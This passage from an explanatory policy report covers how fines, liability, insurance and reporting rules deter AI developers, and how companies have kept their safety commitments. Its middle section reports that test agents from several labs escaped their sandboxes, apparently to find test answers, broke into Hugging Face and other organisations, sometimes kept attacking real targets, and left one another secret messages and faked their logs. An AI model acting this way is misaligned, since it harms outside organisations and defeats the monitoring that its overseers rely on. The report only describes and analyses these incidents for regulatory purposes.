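| EU maximum (3% of turnover) | $900 million | $180 million | $280 million | Yes |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $90 million | $18 million | $118 million | No |
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | $100.2 million | No |

At those odds, only a fine above $500 million makes the tests worthwhile. California would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to impose a fine that large, and its law requires the tests only if the company promised them in its safety framework.

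### Which assumption matters most?

The calculation assumes that the tests cost only $200 million, that the company would lose all its assets in a disaster, and that it pays any fine promptly. If the fine is the EU maximum, the company is $80 million better off testing, a margin of only about 3% of its monthly sales. It would skip the tests if they also delayed a release and the delay cost it more than $80 million in profit. It would also skip them if it thought the chance of a fine was below about 11%.

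The size of the fine matters most, because better detection cannot deter a company if the fine is smaller than what it saves by breaking the rules. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, even a company that was certain to be punished would save $200 million by skipping the tests and pay a fine of $190 million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes instead that, under India's data protection law, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while the maximum fine and the damage to reputation total 3.5 billion, so the company complies if the chance of punishment is above 2.9%. But that combined loss is 35 times the cost of complying, whereas the $900 million fine is 4.5 times the cost of the tests. Both examples also assume that the regulator imposes the maximum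 fine.

Managers don't always act in their company's interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists managers' interest in short-term profits among the distortions that can affect how much care a firm takes. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may not worry much about a fine that arrives after they have left.

### How do the maximum fines compare with revenues?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The table shows the EU's maximum fine for each company, assuming a full year of revenue at that pace, and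 how long each would take to bring in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, so the comparison between them is rough.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | EU maximum at that pace | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $15.3 billion | 1 minute |
| Anthropic | about $17 billion | $2.0 billion | 8 minutes |
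| OpenAI | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | 13 minutes |

The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue for any company this size. It is based on total turnover, including Google's search advertising, so Alphabet could be fined more than seven times as much as Anthropic for the same breach. A month of tests probably wouldn't cost Google seven times what it would cost Anthropic, so the threat of a fine should deter Google more.

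The maximum fine also lags behind a company's growth, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. From January 2027, when 2026 becomes the preceding year, the maximum will be well over $1 billion. A slow investigation can therefore increase the maximum fine if the company keeps growing.

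### How large are EU fines in practice?

The AI Office does not appear to have fined any AI developer yet. The closest precedent is a €200 million fine on the Chinese shopping platform Temu in May 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Like the AI Act, the DSA requires companies to assess their own systemic risks. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of analysing its own platform, according to NewsGhana's *EU Fines Temu €200m Over Dangerous Baby Products*.

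The Commission could check for itself how safe Temu's products were. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that an independent testing organisation bought chargers and baby toys from the platform for the Commission and found that many were dangerous. Consumer groups had also run their own tests and complained. Checking a frontier developer's risk assessment is harder, because outsiders usually can't get a version of the model without its safeguards.

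The fine was the largest yet under the DSA, but it was only about 0.4% of the $54 billion that Temu's parent company earned in 2024. The legal maximum is 6%, so the Commission imposed roughly a fourteenth of what it could have. About a fourteenth of the AI Act's maximum would be $64 million for the company in the example, which is too little to make the tests worthwhile even if the fine were certain.

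Still, a modest fine can have an effect. Temu called the penalty disproportionate but submitted a plan to fix its risk assessment, and the EU backed the plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Temu would have faced further penalties if it had not complied.

The table compares this case with other EU fines. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) describes the two-year process against X. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives the history of Google's search cases. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

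| Case | Law | Fine | Time until the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: misleading verification badges and poor advertising records | DSA | €120 million (2025) | about 2 years |
| Temu: inadequate risk assessment | DSA | €200 million (2026) | 19 months |
| Google: search rankings and app store rules | DMA | €890 million (2026) | 28 months |
| Google: use of location data | Privacy law | €403 million (2026) | about 8 years after the first complaints |
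| Google: favouring its own shopping service | General competition law | €2.42 billion (2017) | about 7 years |

Even €890 million is less than Alphabet takes in on an average day. After the 2017 fine, Google changed how it displayed search results, but in 2026 the Commission found that it was still favouring its own services.

Google's older competition cases are the best guide to how fines fare on appeal, because the DSA and DMA fines are so recent. The EU's highest court upheld the shopping fine. Judges reduced a 2018 fine over the Android operating system by 5%, to €4.125 billion, but the appeals lasted until July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). A lower EU court annulled a third fine, of €1.49 billion, and the Commission is appealing, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play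 store breaches*.

Privacy fines have been collected even more slowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law bars the regulator from collecting a fine until a court confirms it. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator does not consider any of the fines uncollectable, and that many depend on one WhatsApp case before the EU's highest court.

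Google has gone to court to challenge its €403m fine over location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026), so payment is now likely to be delayed as well. The fine followed complaints from as far back as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026).

AI developers probably won't be able to delay payment in the same way. The European Commission itself imposes fines under the rules for AI models, and a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. But a long investigation still makes a fine less of a threat. If the company in the example can earn 10% a year on its money, a $900 million fine seven years from now is equivalent to about $460 million today. With a one-in-five chance of being fined, the expected cost is about $92 million, which is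 no longer enough to make the tests worthwhile.

American pressure could also make large fines less likely. After the €890 million decision, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Kirkwood writes that EU officials denied earlier reports that the Commission had delayed the decision because of how Trump might react. Before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use penalties where appropriate, because the whole system's credibility depended on them.

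### What can cost a company more than a fine?

Losing access to a market may cost more than a fine. Suppose the example company makes a fifth of its sales, or $500 million a month, in the EU. A two-month ban on its products there would cost it up to $1 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the data-backup company Veeam expects regulators to issue more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

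Anthropic's experience in the United States suggests how expensive this could be. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The government's order in June made its two best models unavailable for 19 days. If the order cost Anthropic just a tenth of its sales over those days, the company lost about $240 million, more than the largest fine the EU could have imposed on it in 2026.

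Investors also seem to take such orders more seriously than fines. Alphabet's shares rose 38% in the third quarter of 2025, even though it recorded a $3.5 billion charge for an EU fine that quarter, according to Quartz's *Google quarterly revenue tops $100 billion for first time*. One reason was that an American judge had decided not to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Enthusiasm about AI helped too, so the rise doesn't show exactly how much investors feared a forced sale.

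Companies can challenge orders in court as well as fines. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop transferring users' data to China. Ireland's High Court suspended that order in 2025 and later asked the regulator to reassess it, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. A judge might be more reluctant to suspend an order against a model that could cause a catastrophe, but would probably want good evidence of the danger.

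Daily penalties make it expensive to ignore an order. Under the DMA, they can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For the company in the example, that is about $4.1 million a day, or more than $100 million after 25 days. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for providers of general-purpose models.

A law could also make a company surrender whatever it gained by breaking the rules. On its own, this is too weak if the regulator misses most violations. Skipping the tests saves the company $200 million, so a one-in-five chance of having to give that up costs it only $40 million on average. Skipping the tests would become unprofitable only if the company had to surrender more than five times what it saved. Surrendering profits would work better on top of a fine, especially if an early release had brought in much more than the tests would have cost.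 Article 101 does not list the company's gain among the factors that the Commission must consider when it sets a fine.

Bad publicity can help deter a company when the fine alone is too small. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) suggests that some firms may fear public criticism by the press or a regulator more than a fine. In the example, a $90 million fine would be enough to deter the company if the scandal also cost it more than $410 million, or about 1.4% of its yearly turnover. But customers have to learn what the company did. The Commission announced its fine against X in a press release but refused a request for the full decision, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. The US House of Representatives published the decision instead.

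Whistleblowers make punishment more likely. Suppose a company thinks it has a 5% chance of a $900 million fine, and then learns that its engineers can safely report skipped tests. If that raises its estimate to 20%, the expected fine increases from $45 million to $180 million, and the tests become worthwhile. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets staff answer officials' follow-up questions without revealing who they are. That could be especially useful in a small research team, where a single detail might identify the whistleblower.

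### Can liability and insurance fill the gap?

Damages are a poor deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, and victims may be able to collect less than the company's accounts suggest. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI. But Mint reports that it also had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. After a disaster, customers might leave while suppliers still demanded payment, and victims would have to compete with those suppliers for what was left. A company that expected a government rescue would have even less reason to be careful.

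Some legal scholars want courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company couldn't afford to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but it could afford to pay extra for the smaller accident. Suppose the $200 million of tests would also cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 20% to 10%. With compensation alone, this would add only $5 million to the company's expected savings from testing. To supply most of the missing incentive, a court would have to award nearly $1 billion in punitive damages, about 19 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages also wouldn't help if a catastrophe happened without a smaller accident first.

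Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the risk in advance. If a law required $50 billion of cover, and $200 million of tests halved the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $250 million. If the insurer lowered the premium by the same amount, the company would save more than it spent on the tests, even without the threat of a fine. Shavell showed that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is.

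Companies currently have far less cover than that. OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurers are adding broad AI exclusions to ordinary policies while starting to sell special AI cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurance against cyberattacks developed in the same way, so more cover may become available. But a law that required $50 billion of cover before insurers were willing to sell it would amount to a ban on frontier development.

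### Why did the EU drop its AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people win compensation for harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant safety duty, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

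Making a victim's case easier to prove can change a rich company's decision. As the first section showed, a company able to pay the full $100 billion would skip the tests if its victims had less than a 40% chance of winning. If the directive had raised that chance from 30% to 50%, the tests would have become worthwhile. The directive would not have changed the decision of the company with $20 billion in assets, which would skip the tests even if its victims were sure to win.

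In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. It was also trying to reduce regulation to help European companies compete. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the withdrawal.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will still give victims some help. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless, and courts can make the defect and the causal link easier to prove in technically complex cases. The directive compensates only individuals, so if criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses. Injured patients might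 be able to claim against the developer, but they would first have to show that a model that helped criminals was defective.

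## How did regulators respond when AI agents hacked outsiders in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had broken into three other organisations. The European Commission sent both companies formal questions under the AI Act, and California sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance laws that predate SB 53. By 5 December, no authority had fined either company over the break-ins.

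### What the agents did, and who noticed

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had turned off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that was never meant for release, according to OpenAI (2026). They escaped the isolated test environment onto the internet, apparently to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, Mission Local reports.

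The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company had told the police and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, and a week later it added that they had also used four accounts on other online services during the attack.

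Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had also discovered the unusual activity. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The difference matters because laws that rely on companies to report incidents work only if the companies notice them.

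OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and had found all three break-ins by the next day. It told its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and informed the public on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

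Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the access open. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Continued the attack |
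| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials and some of its systems, through malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Another company's online application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but that distinction makes little difference to the organisations Claude broke into. Checking for internet access beforehand and watching the tests as they ran are ordinary precautions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely.

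Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents, and Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

### What the European Commission has done so far

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over AI models until 2 August.

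The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account based partly on representing AI providers. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

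These requests were a general check on the industry, though the hacks had made some of the questions urgent. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the Commission, told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

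The Commission then investigated OpenAI and Anthropic specifically, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Companies can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request, so the two had more reason to be thorough.

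According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Its anonymous sources said the proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

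Opening formal proceedings four or five months after the powers took effect would be fairly quick for an EU technology case, but a fine would still take time. So far the Commission has obtained only written answers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

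Waiting until 2027 would at least raise the maximum fine for Anthropic, because its revenue grew so much in 2026. But a large fine against an American company would probably anger President Trump.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply to the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". It also contains exemptions for research before a product goes on sale. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over a model that a company is still testing.

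The Commission disagrees, but it has given two different answers. It told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said more narrowly that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

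Which answer applies would determine when the AI Office can step in. Suppose a company starts testing an agent in an improperly sealed environment in March, and the agent escapes in June and attacks a German hospital. Under the first answer, the company may have broken the law in March by failing to deal with an obvious risk, and the AI Office could demand changes before anyone was hurt. Under the second, the Office would have to wait until June. If the agent attacked a company in Texas instead, the Office would also have to show some effect on the EU market.

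The first answer fits the Act's text better. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. A company must also notify the Commission about a large model before training ends, which would make little sense if all the duties began at release. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, also covers development and internal use. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

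OpenAI's prototype is the hardest case for the Commission, because a company becomes a provider under the Act by placing a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one. The Commission can more easily argue that the Act applies to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic developed them as commercial models, although the tests may have taken place before their release. If the courts accepted that the Act never covers unreleased prototypes, a company could avoid the Act by running its most dangerous experiments on models it did not plan to sell.

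Even if the Act applies, some of its strongest remedies would achieve little here. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that doesn't help against a model that was never on sale. OpenAI had shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it by 28 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a provider can say it has switched off one model and is now using another. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, for example by checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code. They could also require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it has fixed the problem.

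OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that fines for the break-ins known by the end of July would be retroactive. Those break-ins all happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the companies already had duties under the Act. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had failed to update its risk assessment after that date, which may be one reason it asked about those updates.

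### What California accuses OpenAI of

Several US states investigated or questioned OpenAI before California sued it. On 24 August, Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A group of 15 states also pressed OpenAI to explain the attack and preserve its records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

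On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, and no court has yet ruled on either.

The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while it broke its own internal policies. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

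The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This resembles the economic argument for regulation in the first section. In its complaint, the state objects that internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

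Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The public evidence for this is only suggestive. OpenAI wrote in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so there was a real trade-off between speed and safety. But to prove that managers knowingly chose speed before the attack, the state would need internal records of what they knew and decided.

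The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, even harmless escapes would help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He said OpenAI had responded extensively and transparently, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

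In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies this. The company says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

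OpenAI is right that its competitors had similar problems, which weakens the idea that its culture alone was to blame. But this doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. If every leading company tests dangerous agents without adequate containment, this may be exactly the kind of race to cut corners that regulation should stop. The timing also helps the state. OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, whereas Anthropic says it did not know about its break-ins until July.

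### What could the court order?

California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay a civil penalty. The penalty would be $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

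If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes. The court might count far more violations, for instance if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

OpenAI could lose much more if it had to give up its profits from unsafe testing. It takes in about $770 million a week, so even a few days' advantage might be worth more than the penalties. But the state would have to show how much profit came from the tests, which would be difficult for a prototype that OpenAI never sold.

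The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models may therefore matter most. They would protect outsiders directly, and OpenAI could not satisfy them by paying a small sum and carrying on as before. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. Much of that evidence could stay private if they settle before trial.

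A fuller account would be valuable because OpenAI limited what outsiders could investigate. It let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the attack, and they reported in late August, but their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine the main questions in California's lawsuit, which are how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

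### Why the lawsuit relies on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, but not SB 53. One allegation resembles a violation of SB 53, which requires a company to follow its published safety framework. However, a company can have internal rules outside that framework, and breaking those would not violate SB 53.

The older laws also give the state more useful remedies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the nuisance claim could lead to an order to make testing safer. An unfair competition claim could cover misleading statements unrelated to the framework. But neither older law sets a standard for how secure an AI test environment must be, so a judge would have to decide this with little precedent.

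State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack either. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack had caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and it began during a safety test, and the law excludes some behaviour in tests.

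The exclusion for tests may be narrower than this suggests, since it covers a model deceiving its developer only in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the state could have argued that they deceived OpenAI in a way the exclusion didn't cover. But it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would have been harder.

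Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether the bill would have prevented the attack. But it would have required outside audits, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was not secure enough.

### What the federal government is investigating

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an industry-wide inquiry after the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. Such inquiries can take years, and the FTC does not appear to have accused any AI company of breaking the law over the summer's break-ins.

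Like California, the FTC has general powers against unfair or deceptive business practices. These powers more clearly suit a case against a company that made false promises about safety than one against a company that was careless but promised nothing.

Hacking is already a federal crime in the US. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack on purpose, the US government would probably have treated it as espionage and eventually brought charges or imposed sanctions. Prosecutors would have a harder case against OpenAI, because they would probably have to show that a person intended the break-in, and an AI agent can hack a system without anyone at the company intending it.

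### How much did regulators learn because of the new laws?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public, which is the best evidence that the AI Act brought information to regulators. They may have done so partly by choice, since both had other reasons to stay on good terms with a future regulator. The Act did not work as well for an incident in May, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required.

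The reporting rules in California's SB 53 did not produce a public account of any of these incidents. The public learned about the main attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and about the hijacked German website from Reuters. The state says OpenAI told it about the 80 losses of control after it had begun investigating the company under its general powers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

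A stricter reporting law would need to cover serious escapes during testing, even if nobody is hurt, and require companies to look for them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records after another company's announcement. The victims it reached had noticed nothing, so the break-ins might have gone unreported if Anthropic had not searched.

KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers did not mean their models had never escaped, and Google's announcement in September supports this. Looking carefully for incidents and publishing the findings may currently invite an investigation, and a company that expects subpoenas and bad publicity has a financial reason not to look too hard. Regulators could reduce that temptation by punishing concealment much more severely than an incident that a company finds and reports promptly.

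## Do companies keep their safety promises, and has the law changed that?

Companies have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, especially those that demand little of them. They have been least reliable about the most demanding promise, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe, and four leading developers have since weakened it. Laws in the EU and California have led companies to produce new documents and have made some promises enforceable, but there is little evidence so far that the laws have made companies more careful.

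### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine others joined over the next year. Among other things, they promised to test their models for serious dangers, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

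In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

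The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other ten ranged from 53% for IBM to 13% for Apple, which had signed last.

Companies did well on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which customers want to know. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 published no evidence that they protected their models' weights from theft.

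A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. But the scoring was generous where the promises were vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

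Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would score as well as one that started testing because of its promise. They recommended that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had done differently.

### The promise to stop

The next promises, made by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below it, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Keeping that promise could mean giving up a product's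 entire revenue while rivals carried on.

The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, found that by the deadline, ten of the 16 companies had not publicly done everything they had promised. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Even the companies that had published frameworks had set vague risk thresholds.

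Four more companies later signed, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral, the leading European developer, was among those that had not.

### What do the frameworks commit companies to do?

The most detailed study of these 12 documents is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It compares the documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. The groups cover how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits and measures risk against them, how it reduces risk, and who makes and checks the decisions.

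Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It got 0% if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it had a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored each criterion, and others then reviewed the scores for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Setting limits | Identifying risks | Overall |
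|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
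| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The frameworks were weakest on the decisions that would cost a company most. No company said what probability of a catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

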